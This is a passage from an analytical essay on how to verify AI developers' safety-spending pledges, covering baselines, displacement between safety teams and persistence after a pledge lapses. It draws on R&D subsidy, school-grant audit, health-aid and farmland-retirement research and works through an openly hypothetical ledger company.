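A company may already have decided to expand its safety work. Suppose the ledger company's board had approved a plan to raise covered work to 8% of R&D by year 3 before anyone proposed a pledge. The baseline would then be $240 million, and the pledge would have added only $60 million. A plan like this is probably the best guide to what managers intended, because they know things that aren't in last year's accounts, such as which research programmes are about to grow.

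A company's own spending plan is the easiest baseline to manipulate, since the company writes it. Managers who expect to make a pledge can first draft a plan that budgets little for safety. If they keep several forecasts, they can later present the lowest one as the baseline.

A plan deserves more trust if the company used it to hire people and order chips, because an artificially low plan would have left its teams short of both. A checker can also compare the company's past plans with its actual spending. If the ledger company had regularly spent 20% more on safety than it planned, a checker could raise the baseline from $240 million to $288 million, which would leave only $12 million as the effect of the pledge.

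Contracts record part of the plan for compute. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic refers to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, so its orders show roughly how much compute it expected to have. But the company runs that compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. An outsider with every contract still would not know how much of the compute Anthropic had intended for safety.

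### Comparison with other companies

Companies that made no pledge can show what might have happened without one. The table gives invented figures for the share of R&D spending that the ledger company and three others put into the kinds of safety work covered by the pledge.

| | Year −2 | Year −1 | Year 0 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger company (pledged after year 0) | 3.0% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 10.0% |
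| Company A | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Company B | 4.0% | 4.6% | 5.5% | 9.0% |
| Company C | 6.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% |

The first method, *difference-in-differences*, compares the change at the company that pledged with the average change at the other three. Safety spending at the company that pledged rose from 4% to 10% of its budget, or 6 percentage points. The average at the other three rose from 4% to 6% over the same years, or 2 points. Subtracting the second change from the first leaves 4 points, which is $120 million of the pledging company's year-3 budget. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that raised safety spending equally at all four companies, such as a new law.

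This works only if, without the pledge, the ledger company's share would have risen by as many points as the average of the others. Nobody can test that directly, but the years before the pledge offer some evidence against it. Between year −2 and year 0, the ledger company's share rose by one point, while the average of the others did not change because the fall at Company C cancelled the rises at A and B.

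*Synthetic control* deals with this by weighting the other companies to reproduce the pledging company's history before the pledge, rather than averaging them equally. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. In this example, half of A plus half of B gives 3.0%, 3.4% and 4.0%, an exact match, so C gets no weight. The checker then applies the same weights to year 3, where half of 4% plus half of 9% gives a baseline of 6.5%. The 3.5-point gap between this baseline and the company's actual spending is worth $105 million.

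Real data would never match this neatly, and three years of agreement could be a coincidence. The usual safeguard is to repeat the calculation for each of the other companies as if it had made the pledge. If large gaps also appear at companies that promised nothing, the gap at the pledging company is weak evidence that the pledge caused it.

There are too few frontier developers for this safeguard to prove much. With four companies, each has a one-in-four chance of showing the largest gap even if the pledge did nothing. A checker would need 19 comparison companies to lower that chance to the conventional one in twenty, but there aren't 19 frontier developers, and most publish no regular figures for safety spending. A single event can also distort the baseline in such a small group. For example, any company measured against OpenAI would seem to have added less after OpenAI expanded its monitoring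 in response to the Hugging Face attack.

A company can influence the estimate by choosing which rivals it is compared with, even though it cannot easily set their budgets. Difference-in-differences would credit the ledger company with $150 million if it were compared only with C, but $75 million if compared only with B. The pledge may also lead A and B to raise their own safety spending to keep up. This would raise the baseline, so a pledge that changed the whole industry could appear to have had very little effect. If every leading developer signs the same pledge, no leading developer remains to serve as a comparison.

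### Companies that already meant to spend

A company that already plans to spend more on safety gives up almost nothing by pledging to do so, and it gets credit for the pledge. A company that expects to cut safety work has a good reason not to pledge. Companies that pledge may therefore differ from the rest before the pledge has any effect, a problem known as *selection*. Difference-in-differences, which compares how spending changes in the two groups, removes a constant gap between them but not a difference in how fast they already planned to increase safety spending.

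The White House commitments of 2023 show how hard it is to tell whether a commitment changes what companies do or attracts companies that would have done the same anyway. Wang and colleagues found that companies that signed earlier tended to score higher on keeping the commitments. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, and all six signed in the first round, in July 2023. Apple signed last, in July 2024, and scored lowest, at 13% compared with an average of 53%.

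Signing may have changed what companies did, and the early signatories had longer to change. The scores use information published up to the end of 2024, so Apple had only about five months after signing. But OpenAI and Anthropic were already testing their models for dangerous abilities before they made commitments to the White House, so they could score well by continuing what they were already doing. Voluntary pollution schemes such as the US 33/50 programme pose the same problem, because firms that were already cutting emissions could join. The scores also depend on what companies chose to publish, so they partly measure openness.

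The most convincing way to avoid selection bias is to study cases where something other than the company's choice decided who took part. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026) describes two studies in which Einiö used this approach to evaluate Finnish research grants. European Union rules directed more grant money to thinly populated regions, so some firms received more support for a reason unrelated to their research plans. Einiö found that the grants increased the firms' own R&D spending. AI developers, by contrast, choose for themselves whether to make safety pledges, usually after discussing it with the people who set their budgets.

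### Evidence from research subsidies

Studies of R&D subsidies address a related question on a much larger scale. When a government helps pay for a company's research, the company may do more research, or it may use the public money in place of its own. Economists call this substitution *crowding out*.

Dimos and Pugh (2016), in *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies*, combined the results of 52 studies. They rejected crowding out as the typical result, but found no evidence of substantial additionality either. Individual results varied a great deal, and Ugur and Trushin point out that more than 40% of those estimates showed crowding out or no effect. A study's result depended particularly on how it dealt with unobserved differences between firms, as one would expect if the firms that win subsidies were different to begin with.

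A newer analysis, *The relative effectiveness of R&D tax credits and R&D subsidies* (Dimos, Pugh and colleagues, 2022), estimates that an extra dollar of public support leads a company to spend about 7.5 cents more of its own money on R&D. The analysis uses 251 estimates for tax credits and 347 for subsidies. Among other corrections, it adjusts for the tendency of researchers and journals to publish only statistically significant results. An imprecise study can reach significance only by finding a large effect, so if weak results go unpublished, the published effects will be larger where the margin of error is larger. Analysts can fit that relationship to estimate the effect without the bias.

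The 7.5 cents is the company's own extra spending, on top of the public dollar. A company that added the subsidy to its existing budget would score zero, and one that used it to replace its own spending (crowding out) would score below zero. Only 8.4% of the subsidy estimates showed crowding out. On average, companies seem to spend the public money on research and slightly increase their own research spending.

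Fornaro is more positive, concluding that public support is strongly effective in stimulating private R&D. The disagreement is probably due in part to method, because Fornaro summarises studies one by one without pooling them or adjusting for unpublished results. It may also reflect a real difference in the effect of subsidies, which Dimos and colleagues found had grown over time. Neither review suggests that companies usually keep the money without spending more on R&D.

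This is mildly encouraging for pledges that bring in outside money, such as Nvidia's donation of compute to British researchers. It is much weaker evidence about a developer's promise to spend its own budget. That promise brings in no new money, so the company has a strong incentive to meet it by counting work it would have paid for anyway.

One finding about design may carry over better. Dimos and colleagues found that tax credits worked best in "incremental" schemes, which reward only the R&D above a threshold. In an equivalent safety pledge, a developer would promise a stated increase over a recorded baseline instead of a total. They also warn that typical studies in this field are too small to detect effects of this size reliably. A comparison of AI developers would include far fewer companies than those studies do.

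### How auditors check American school grants

US education officials have had to make additionality something an auditor can test. Title I is a large federal programme that funds extra help for children from low-income families. To stop school districts from accepting the grant and cutting their own spending by the same amount, Congress attached two rules. GAO's *Disadvantaged Students* (2003), a report by Congress's audit office, examined how six states enforced them.

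The *maintenance-of-effort* rule requires a district's spending from state and local funds, in total or per student, to be at least 90% of what it was the year before. Officials told GAO that this was straightforward because the numbers were already in the annual accounts.

A 90% floor would be a nearly useless test for AI developers. The ledger company could cut covered spending by a tenth every year, from $40 million to about $29 million in year 3, and pass each time. By then, safety spending would have fallen below 1% of R&D. A floor set as a share of R&D would avoid this problem and keep the arithmetic simple, but it would still detect only cuts and could not show that the pledge had added anything.

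The *supplement-not-supplant* rule is much closer to additionality. Districts must use the federal money to add to what they would otherwise have had from other sources. Auditors therefore have to decide what a district would have done without the federal money, and GAO found that they often struggled to do so.

In practice, officials start from presumptions, and Oregon's guidance on a related grant, Title IV-A, gives two. Officials presume a district is replacing its own money if it uses the grant for something the law already requires, or something it paid for with state or local money the previous year. The district can overcome the second presumption with written evidence that a budget cut would have ended the activity. A checker could treat a safety pledge the same way, presuming that work in last year's budget was not additional unless the company had records to show otherwise.

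The approach fails when money is pooled. Many schools combine federal, state and local funds to improve the whole school, so auditors cannot tell which dollar paid for which teacher. GAO judged the rule unworkable for such schools and suggested that Congress drop it for them and consider raising the 90% floor. Compute that a company shares across all its workloads poses much the same difficulty.

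Comparisons failed for other reasons too. San Diego had reorganised its programmes so thoroughly that the previous year's spending could not be matched to the new ones. In Glendale, Arizona, every school received Title I money, so there was no school without it to compare them with.

Even where auditors could compare schools, their findings could be disputed. In Duval County, Florida, they found that 5 of the 72 Title I schools received significantly less state and local money per pupil than the average school, and they questioned $2.5 million of spending. The district replied that other factors could explain the gap, such as higher salaries for more experienced teachers. The state decided that the auditors had not proved their case.

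The evidence was stronger in Philadelphia, where investigators could read the accounting entries. For *Philadelphia School District's Controls Over Federal Expenditures* (2010), the U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General reviewed 110 transfers between accounts from the 2005–06 school year, worth $47.7 million, and concluded that $6.98 million of federal money had replaced state and local funds. The district had first paid for most of the items with non-federal money, then moved the cost to federal grants at the end of the year. Its budget director had prepared spreadsheets projecting the "deficit relief" from such transfers.

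The inspectors could use two baselines for $5.2 million of consulting and other contracts, because the district had paid for them with non-federal money in earlier years and had budgeted to do so again. The district objected that it could not be presumed able to pay without the grants, since its general fund had ended the year $66.1 million in deficit. The inspectors replied that it had already paid, and it would need budgets, minutes or similar documents from the time to change their minds.

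Philadelphia disagreed with the finding, and the inspectors narrowed it after the district pointed out that different rules applied inside schools. One bad case also can't show how often districts replace their own money. A later GAO report, also titled *Disadvantaged Students*, notes that Title I oversight was not designed to estimate how common violations are.

Since Congress changed the Title I test in 2015, a district has had to show that its method for distributing state and local money gives each school what it would receive if it had no Title I grant. The first example in the federal guidance, *Supplement not Supplant* (2019), is a formula based on student characteristics. Auditors can check that such a method exists and that the district followed it, which is easier than reconstructing what officials would otherwise have decided. According to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 348254*, auditors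 reported a material weakness, a serious failure of internal control, at the Manchester School District in New Hampshire for 2024 because it lacked a written method. The details still vary between grants, as the Oklahoma State Department of Education's *Elementary and Secondary Education Act (ESEA) Supplement not Supplant (SNS) Requirements* (2026) explains.

A developer could copy this by writing down how it allocates compute to safety teams before it makes a pledge, then adding the pledged compute to what that rule provides. It could still write a rule that allocates them little compute. But its teams would have to work under that rule, and a checker could apply it to earlier years to see whether it matched what the company had actually given them.

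### Recording the baseline in advance

Nobody can observe what a company would have done without its pledge, so every baseline is a guess that no audit can confirm. The five baselines used for the ledger company illustrate this.

| Baseline for year 3 | Expected covered spending ($ million) | Additional part of the 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Year-0 amount | 40 | 260 |
| Year-0 share (4%) | 120 | 180 |
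| Difference-in-differences (6%) | 180 | 120 |
| Synthetic control (6.5%) | 195 | 105 |
| Company's earlier plan (8%) | 240 | 60 |

The objection is correct, but it counts more against precise claims than against baselines. If nobody chooses a baseline until year 3, the company will favour $40 million and its critics will favour $240 million, and both can defend their choice. If the company recorded a baseline of 4% of R&D before it made the pledge, it can claim no more than $180 million in additional spending, rather than $260 million, unless it explains publicly why its own figure was wrong. The true effect might still be $60 million.

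A recorded baseline can go out of date as circumstances change, so the company should also record in advance what would change it. For example, it could state that any covered work that becomes a legal requirement will move into the baseline, so that it can't count legally required work as additional spending. If a new law then required $30 million of safety work that the baseline did not already include, the company's claim in year 3 would drop from $180 million to $150 million.

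A company might deliberately record a low baseline. An independent checker could limit this by comparing it with several years of past spending and with board-approved plans. The checker would need to do this before the pledge begins, while the people who wrote the plans still work there and nobody yet knows which baseline will look best.

For the older pledges, a checker can only reconstruct a baseline from surviving records. But Nvidia's five-year pledge has barely started, so the company could still publish how much compute it was giving British safety researchers before October 2026 and how much more it had already planned to give.

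## Displacement: when covered spending rises and other safety work shrinks

All five baselines for the ledger company are estimates of what it would have spent on covered work. The company could exceed all five while cutting funding for its other safety teams, so a checker has to look at uncovered spending as well.

The company spent $60 million on uncovered safety work in year 0, which was 6% of R&D. At the same share it would have spent $180 million in year 3, but it still spent only $60 million. If the pledge caused the shortfall, it displaced $120 million of other safety work. Covered spending in year 3 was $180 million higher than it would have been at its year-0 share. Subtracting the displaced $120 million leaves a gain of $60 million, or 2% of year-3 R&D.

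Managers at the company could cause this displacement without cutting any budget, by holding the uncovered teams' budgets flat while the rest of R&D grew.

The calculation works only if the gain in covered work and the loss in other safety work are measured against the same kind of baseline. Relative to year-0 amounts, covered work gained $260 million and the pledge displaced nothing. Subtracting the other method's $120 million loss from that $260 million would give a meaningless $140 million.

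If the company's earlier plan, which gave 8% of R&D to covered work, also gave 2% to other safety work, the pledge displaced nothing and its effect on total safety spending is again $60 million. It therefore makes sense to estimate the effect on the total before asking which teams gained and which lost.

### Why following the money isn't enough

Economists call money *fungible* when one dollar can take the place of another. Suppose a foundation gives a developer $5 million for red teaming, and the developer had already budgeted $5 million of its own for the same tests. The developer spends the grant on red teaming, as promised, and puts its own $5 million into training a larger model. An auditor who traced the grant would find that it paid for red teaming, although its real effect was to fund the larger model.

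Compute is especially easy to substitute in this way when all of a company's workloads share it, as at Anthropic. Staff are less interchangeable, since a security engineer can't immediately take over an interpretability project. But a company can still decide which team gets its next hires.

### Four routes

Developers can move resources between safety teams. For example, a developer that has pledged to expand alignment research might transfer 15 of its 40 security engineers to that work. The alignment team grows as promised, but fewer people protect the model's weights from theft.

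A developer can also offset an increase in one kind of safety spending with a cut in another. Suppose a pledge is measured in compute, and the developer raises a safety team's compute budget from $20 million to $50 million a year while letting its payroll fall from $40 million to $15 million. The company can truthfully report $30 million more compute for safety, but its total spending on the team rose by only $5 million.

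A cost can move *between legal entities*, such as a developer and an affiliated company or foundation. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, explains that Anthropic's structure includes a Public Benefit Fund that will hold non-voting shares. A hypothetical company might have a similar fund that gives $10 million a year to outside safety researchers. If the company pledges $10 million for the same researchers and the fund stops its grants, the company's safety spending rises but the researchers receive nothing extra. After the pledge lapses, the fund may resume its grants, and the company will appear to have abandoned work that continues.

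Finally, a developer can bring later spending forward into the commitment period. If outside testing costs $20 million a year, the developer could pay for years 3, 4 and 5 in year 3. The spending figures would then overstate testing by $40 million in year 3 and understate it by $20 million in each of the two years after the commitment lapses.

### How much health aid do governments offset?

Some of the most contested estimates of displacement come from foreign aid for health. When a donor gives a government money for health, the government still decides how much of its own revenue to spend on health. *Public financing of health in developing countries* (Lu, Schneider and colleagues, 2010) estimated that, between 1995 and 2006, each dollar of health aid to a government reduced the government's own health spending by between $0.43 and $1.14. A dollar of aid could therefore raise total health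 spending by as much as 57 cents or lower it by as much as 14 cents.

Across all developing countries, governments' own health spending nearly doubled over the same period. In these estimates, displacement mostly means that spending grew more slowly than it would have without the aid, as in the ledger. Aid to non-governmental bodies, by contrast, increased governments' own spending.

Stanford researchers Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid reanalysed the data in 2012 and argued that a few outliers drove the result. They later retracted their paper because of errors in its statistical model and reporting. In *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement* (2013), they acknowledged the retraction but maintained that displacement varied between countries, and that some governments showed none or even spent more as aid rose.

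David Roodman's criticism has held up better. In *The Aid Fungibility Debate and Medical Journal Peer Review* (Center for Global Development, 2012), he accepted that the correlation between more aid and lower domestic spending might be real but questioned its cause, since donors may send more aid to governments that spend little on health. To address this, Lu and colleagues used *instruments*, variables meant to isolate changes in aid that the government's own spending did not cause. Roodman pointed out that the usual test of whether instruments are valid becomes unreliable when there are too many of them. As he used fewer, they began to do badly on the test.

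The original team was not persuaded. In *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed to Fully Measure the Displacement* (2013), Murray, Dieleman and colleagues, a group that included two of the 2010 authors, put displacement at 46 cents per dollar, with a 95% confidence interval from 24 to 67 cents. That interval covers statistical uncertainty within their model but not the possibility that the model reverses cause and effect. A more recent study, *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing*, also links aid that passes through government budgets to lower government health spending relative to GDP. This supports the correlation, which Roodman had not disputed.

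Displacement of health aid is probably common, but nobody has established its average size. Similar behaviour appears in rich countries. Batniji and Bendavid cite evidence that American state and local governments displaced 10 to 75 cents of every dollar they received from a higher level of government.

Roodman's objection applies to AI developers. A company that is already losing interest in security might announce an alignment pledge to answer its critics. Alignment spending would grow and security spending would shrink, but the pledge would not have caused the cut. The ledger's $120 million is displacement only if the uncovered teams would have kept their 6% without the pledge.

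The health data are also prone to a subtraction error. As Murray and colleagues explain, the World Health Organization's figures for government health spending include aid that passes through the government, so researchers subtract the aid to estimate what the government spent itself. If they overstate the aid, their estimate of domestic spending is too low by the same amount. The ledger company's total safety spending in year 3 was $360 million. If it recorded covered spending as $330 million instead of $300 million and subtracted that from the total, uncovered spending would appear to be $30 million instead of $60 million, and displacement would appear to be $150 million. A developer should therefore measure its uncovered work directly rather than calculate it by subtraction.

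Murray and colleagues also note that no one knows whether governments restore their own spending when aid falls. Likewise, a checker can't assume that once a pledge lapses, the developer will rebuild the teams it had shrunk.

How funding is designed may affect how much other spending it displaces. Batniji and Bendavid describe a study suggesting that governments in Rwanda, Honduras and Thailand increased their own HIV spending in response to donors' funding. They suggest that aid is less likely to displace domestic money if it extends existing programmes than if it pays for activities the government was already funding. This is another reason for a developer to pledge either an increase over a recorded baseline or money for a kind of work it has never funded.

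Some donors require governments to contribute their own money. One donor quoted in *Development partner influence on domestic health financing contributions in Senegal* expected the government to add at least 25% of what the donor provided. But a government can fund its contribution by cutting another health programme. Senegalese officials disagreed about whether aid displaced domestic spending, so interviews with a developer's managers may not establish whether covered spending displaced other safety work.

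### Retired farmland

Since the 1980s, the US Conservation Reserve Program has paid farmers to stop cultivating environmentally sensitive land. Farmers can undo some of the benefit by ploughing other land, which economists call *slippage*. *Slippage Effects of the Conservation Reserve Program* (Wu, 2000) estimated that for every 100 acres of cropland retired in the central United States, farmers converted 20 acres of other land to crops.

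Those 20 acres cancelled 9% of the programme's reduction in water erosion and 14% of its reduction in wind erosion. Less benefit was lost than acreage, presumably because the newly ploughed land was less prone to erosion than the land it replaced. Similarly, how much protection the company lost depends on what the uncovered teams would have done with the $120 million in the ledger, not only on the amount.

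Roberts and Bucholtz (2005), in *Slippage in the Conservation Reserve Program or Spurious Correlation*, replicated Wu's result but challenged it. Farmers are more likely to move marginal land into and out of cultivation than other land. A region with a lot of marginal land can therefore have both high enrolment and a lot of new ploughing, even if neither causes the other. After correcting for this and other statistical problems, they found "no convincing evidence of slippage."

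Wu argued in a 2005 reply, also titled *Slippage Effects of the Conservation Reserve Program*, that their account of enrolment did not fit the programme's rules or the data. In a 2006 rejoinder, they disputed his statistical test, including his use of the land's erodibility as an instrument.

Hellerstein's *USDA Land Retirement Programs*, a summary for the US Department of Agriculture, reports both sides and adds a separate estimate that about 8% of the enrolled land would have left production anyway. This 8% is a failure of additionality, which a checker has to deduct separately from slippage. If Wu is right, 100 enrolled acres reduce cropland by about 72 acres, after deducting 8 for land farmers would have retired anyway and 20 for newly ploughed land. If his critics are right, only the 8 acres are deducted, and the reduction is about 92.

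The two sides used the same data but disagreed about why some regions enrolled more land than others, so repeating Wu's calculation could not settle their dispute. Regional totals don't include those reasons. A checker inside an AI developer has an advantage because budget requests and transfer approvals may record why a security team lost its compute.

### Effects on rivals

Slippage can happen on enrolled farms or on other farms. Uchida's *Evaluation of the Conservation Reserve Program* used records of individual farms and found that the average farm enrolling part of its land converted 25% of its uncultivated land to crops as a result. Slippage also happens through the market, because retiring land reduces the harvest and raises prices, which encourages other farmers to plant more. Carey's *The Relevance of Offsetting Policy Effects* estimated this market effect at 8.13% to 22.6% for wheat.

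Roberts and Bucholtz argued that Wu's data could not measure the price effect. A national price rise reaches farmers everywhere, so comparing regions won't reveal its effect.

AI developers compete for a small number of safety researchers and a limited supply of chips. If one developer meets its pledge by hiring 30 researchers from its rivals' safety teams, and the rivals can't replace them, its ledger correctly records 30 more people even though the industry has gained none. Rivals might instead respond by expanding their own safety work, in which case the industry gains more than the ledger records.

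These effects should be estimated separately. Subtracting rivals' losses from the developer's additional spending would make its persistence ratio depend on other companies' hiring, which the developer doesn't control. A government deciding whether to seek pledges from the whole industry would need both the ratio and this estimate.

### A ledger that has to balance

The constraint in Gan's model, that extra compute for one use must come out of another, can also make displacement visible in a company's accounts. Let *R* be total R&D, *C* covered safety work, *U* uncovered safety work and *K* everything else:

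*R* = *C* + *U* + *K*

Dividing each category by *R* gives its share. The shares always add up to 100%, so when the covered share rises, the other shares combined must fall by the same amount, and the ledger shows which ones fell.

| Category | Year 0 | Year 3 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered safety work | 4% | 10% | +6 |
| Uncovered safety work | 6% | 2% | −4 |
| All other R&D | 90% | 88% | −2 |
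| Total | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Four of the six points that covered spending gained came from other safety work, and two came from the rest of R&D. The table cannot prove that the pledge caused these changes, but the company can no longer publish the rise in covered spending without also publishing the four-point fall in other safety work.

For this to work, the developer has to assign every unit of R&D to exactly one category. A project that serves two purposes can go into a "mixed" category, as long as nobody counts it twice. The categories must also sum to a total that an independent auditor has checked. Otherwise, the developer could leave a shrinking team out of its report. Whenever the developer moves an activity between categories, it should log the change and restate past years under the new definition.

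Restating the year-0 figures guards against relabelling, including between two kinds of safety work. For example, $30 million of the covered spending in year 3 might be security monitoring, which the company counted as uncovered in year 0, when it cost $10 million. The restated year-0 figures are $50 million covered and $50 million uncovered. Uncovered work at its old share would then have cost $150 million in year 3, so the displacement is $90 million instead of $120 million, because the other $30 million was only reclassified. The gain in total safety spending remains $60 million.

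Published figures are still far from this level of detail. Tom's Hardware breaks down Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute and infrastructure bill for the first half of 2026 into serving customers, free access to Claude, and a single figure for training, research and internal use. These three parts add up to the full bill, and safety work is not listed separately.

*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) suggests that companies disclose their quarterly compute spending on three stages of training, safety work and inference. That would be a considerable improvement, but each major kind of safety work needs its own line. With only one line for safety, readers of the invented company's report would see safety spending rise from 10% to 12%, but not that the uncovered teams' share had fallen from 6% to 2%.

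The balancing rule works better against some of the four routes than others.

| Route | Does the balancing rule catch it? | What else a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Between safety teams | Yes, with a line for each major kind of safety work | Nothing more |
| Between units | Yes, if a single total in money includes both compute and staff | Separate compute and staff figures, to see what the team lost |
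| Between legal entities | No | Group-wide accounts and the spending of any linked foundation |
| Across time | Partly | Records of when teams used the resources, and figures from after the lapse |

A developer's own accounts can balance while an affiliate bears a cost, so they don't reveal transfers between entities. Group-wide accounts combine a parent company with the businesses it controls and cancel the payments between them. They may leave out a foundation that the parent doesn't control, so the company should name any such body and report what that body spends on safety.

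A company that brings spending forward can also pass the check, because the categories will add up every year. The ledger should record testing and compute when the safety teams use them, not when the company pays. That would spread the cost of the prepaid testing contract over its three years. But if the company ran three years' worth of tests in year 3, the record would be accurate, and the gap would appear only in later figures.

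### When moving money is good management

A manager could reasonably object that this treats sensible decisions as suspicious. Safety teams finish projects and new dangers appear, so a well-run company will sometimes move resources between safety projects.

The aid literature gives this objection some support. Batniji and Bendavid argue that how a government uses displaced money matters more than how much is displaced, since it might build a water chlorination plant or buy new cars for the cabinet. They cite a study that found that aid kept in its intended sector did no more for economic growth or infant mortality than displaced aid, and that displacement was not associated with bad governance. *The impact of official development assistance for health on health outcomes* reports that the few studies on the question found that health outcomes did not depend on whether governments had shifted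 the money.

Spending more on safety early and less later can also be good policy. In Gan's main scenario, full-speed development is assumed to have a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Devoting a constant, higher share of compute to safety lowers that to about 58%. A plan that costs customers the same, but starts with more than a third of compute on safety and gradually reduces the share to 5%, lowers it to 51%. These numbers depend on the scenario's assumptions, but a checker who treated every early peak as manipulation would penalise the better plan.

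The objection is a good argument against forbidding transfers, but the balancing rule only requires the company to record them. The log could include the manager's reason for each transfer. For example, a company could record that it moved security engineers after they had finished a two-year project, and a reader could see whether the move began before or after the pledge.

The comparison with governments is also limited, because money taken from a health ministry may go to schools or clean water, whereas money taken from an AI developer's safety teams may go into making its models more capable. The pledge can also distort the choice, because managers who must reach 10% on covered work have a reason to take people from security even when security needs them more. Even a wise transfer adds no money to safety. The ledger company may have had excellent reasons for holding its other teams at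 $60 million, but it should still claim only $60 million of additional safety spending, not $180 million.

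## Persistence: how to measure what remains after the end date

In year 5, two years after its pledge expired, the ledger company still spent $300 million on covered safety work. Its spending was fully maintained in dollars, but it had fallen from 10% of R&D to 6% because R&D had kept growing.

Uncovered work, by contrast, rose from 2% to 4.5% of R&D. To measure how much of the pledge's effect survived, a checker has to add covered and uncovered work and subtract the baseline. The table again uses the year-0 share as the baseline, which was 10% of R&D for all safety work. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

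| | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| R&D | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Covered safety spending | 300 (10%) | 300 (6%) |
| Uncovered safety spending | 60 (2%) | 225 (4.5%) |
| Total safety spending | 360 (12%) | 525 (10.5%) |
| Baseline | 300 (10%) | 500 (10%) |
| Additional spending | 60 (2%) | 25 (0.5%) |

The persistence ratio divides the later gain by the earlier one, with both as shares of R&D:

(10.5% − 10%) / (12% − 10%) = 0.5 / 2 = 25%

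So a quarter of the additional spending lasted. Covered work alone would give (6 − 4) / (10 − 4), or 33%, but that figure leaves out the uncovered teams, whose share was four points below its year-0 level in year 3 and still 1.5 points below it in year 5. The ratio can also be negative. If total safety spending had dropped to 9% of R&D, the ratio would be −50%, and the company would be spending less than it would have without the pledge.

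### Shares or dollars

In dollars, the ratio for the same accounts is 25 / 60, or 42%. It always equals the ratio in shares multiplied by the factor by which R&D grew between the two years, which here is five thirds.

In a fast-growing company, the gap between the ratio measured in shares and the ratio measured in dollars becomes very large. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. He estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. If the ledger company's R&D spending had quadrupled annually after the lapse, it would have grown sixteenfold by year 5, and a ratio of 25% measured in shares would have been 400% measured in dollars. You's figures include the cost of serving customers, so R&D spending may be growing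 more slowly.

Shares can also mislead when budgets shrink. If a company halves both its R&D spending and its safety spending after the commitment lapses, its ratio stays at 100%, even though it may have let half its safety researchers go.

A manager might also object that a constant share is a lot to ask of a growing company. In Gan's scenario compute doubles every six months, so a team with a constant 5% share has twice as much compute after half a year. The manager could argue that a company that keeps the same safety teams at full strength shouldn't have to report a partial reversal. The best answer is that safety research has to keep up with the research that makes models more capable, which is also growing. This assumes that the need for safety work rises roughly in line with R&D, which is plausible but unproven. Either unit is defensible if the company chooses it before the commitment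 starts, when it doesn't yet know which one will make its year 5 results look better.

### A fragile number

The ratio is very sensitive to the baseline. If the company would have spent 10.5% of R&D on safety without the pledge, instead of 10%, there is no year-5 gain and the ratio falls to zero. If it would have spent 9.5%, the ratio rises to 40%. The baselines discussed earlier differ by well over half a percentage point, so the company should publish a range of ratios. It should also publish the two gains, because a ratio of 25% doesn't show whether the pledge originally added 2% of R&D or 0.02%.

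The result also depends on which year of the commitment goes into the denominator. Suppose the pledge added 0.5% of R&D in year 1, while the company was still hiring, then 3% in year 2 and 2% in year 3. Dividing the year-5 gain of 0.5% by each of these gives 100%, 17% and 25%. Dividing it by the three-year average gives 27%, and the company can't improve that figure by picking a convenient year.

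### Three paths after a lapse

The ledger has only one figure from after the commitment lapsed, and very different spending histories could have produced it. The table shows additional safety spending as a percentage of R&D on three possible paths.

| Path | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden drop | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradual decline | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
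| Lasting rise | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

On the first path, one company closes most of a programme as soon as the pledge expires. On the second, another company stops replacing people who leave. Both paths give a ratio of 25% in year 5, but a year later the first company still has a quarter of its gain and the second has none.

A decline can begin well before the end date. Researchers who know their funding stops in December start looking for other jobs in the summer, and managers hesitate to hire for a team that may not exist in a year. Developers buy some of their compute a year or more ahead, so a company that doesn't plan to keep up its safety spending may leave safety work out of its orders while the commitment is still in force.

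An early decline also makes persistence look better than it was, because it lowers the year-3 figure in the denominator. This is another reason to average over the whole commitment.

### Why some spending lasts

A company is more likely to continue an activity once it has paid the cost of starting it. Suppose a secure testing facility costs $30 million to build and $20 million a year to run, and managers value its results at $22 million a year. Over five years it would cost $130 million and return $110 million, so they would not build it on their own. If a pledge leads them to build it anyway, they would keep it open after the pledge lapsed, because they cannot recover the $30 million and each further year returns $22 million for $20 million. If they valued the results at $15 million a year, they would close it.

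In the working paper *Sunk costs, extensive R&D subsidies and permanent inducement effects*, Arqué-Castells and Mohnen (2012) estimated both kinds of cost using data on about 2,000 Spanish manufacturers. They described each firm's decision with two thresholds: the subsidy it would need to start doing R&D and the subsidy it would need to continue. If a firm needs help to start but none to continue, a single subsidy can have a permanent effect. They concluded that subsidies designed to bring firms into R&D were a feasible and efficient way to increase the number doing it.

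The published version, *Sunk Costs, Extensive R&D Subsidies and Permanent Inducement Effects* (Arqué-Castells and Mohnen, 2015), still found a substantial effect from one-off subsidies in simulations. But it also found that the recurring costs of R&D were considerably higher than the costs of starting, and were the obstacle for many more firms. A temporary subsidy doesn't remove a recurring cost, so many of those firms would presumably stop doing R&D when the subsidy ended.

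This is only a rough guide to AI developers, because they already do safety research and are deciding how much to do. It applies most closely to a pledge to begin a new kind of work. It is still useful to separate costs that recur every year, such as salaries and compute, from the cost of building test environments, datasets and monitoring software, which remain after the people who built them have moved on.

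In its recent expansion of safety work, Anthropic moved staff and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The clusters will probably stay in use for years, but the staff could return to their old teams almost immediately, and those teams may want them when the postponed training run begins in January. To check whether the expansion lasted, a verifier should count the staff again some months into that run.

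### Why companies cut back

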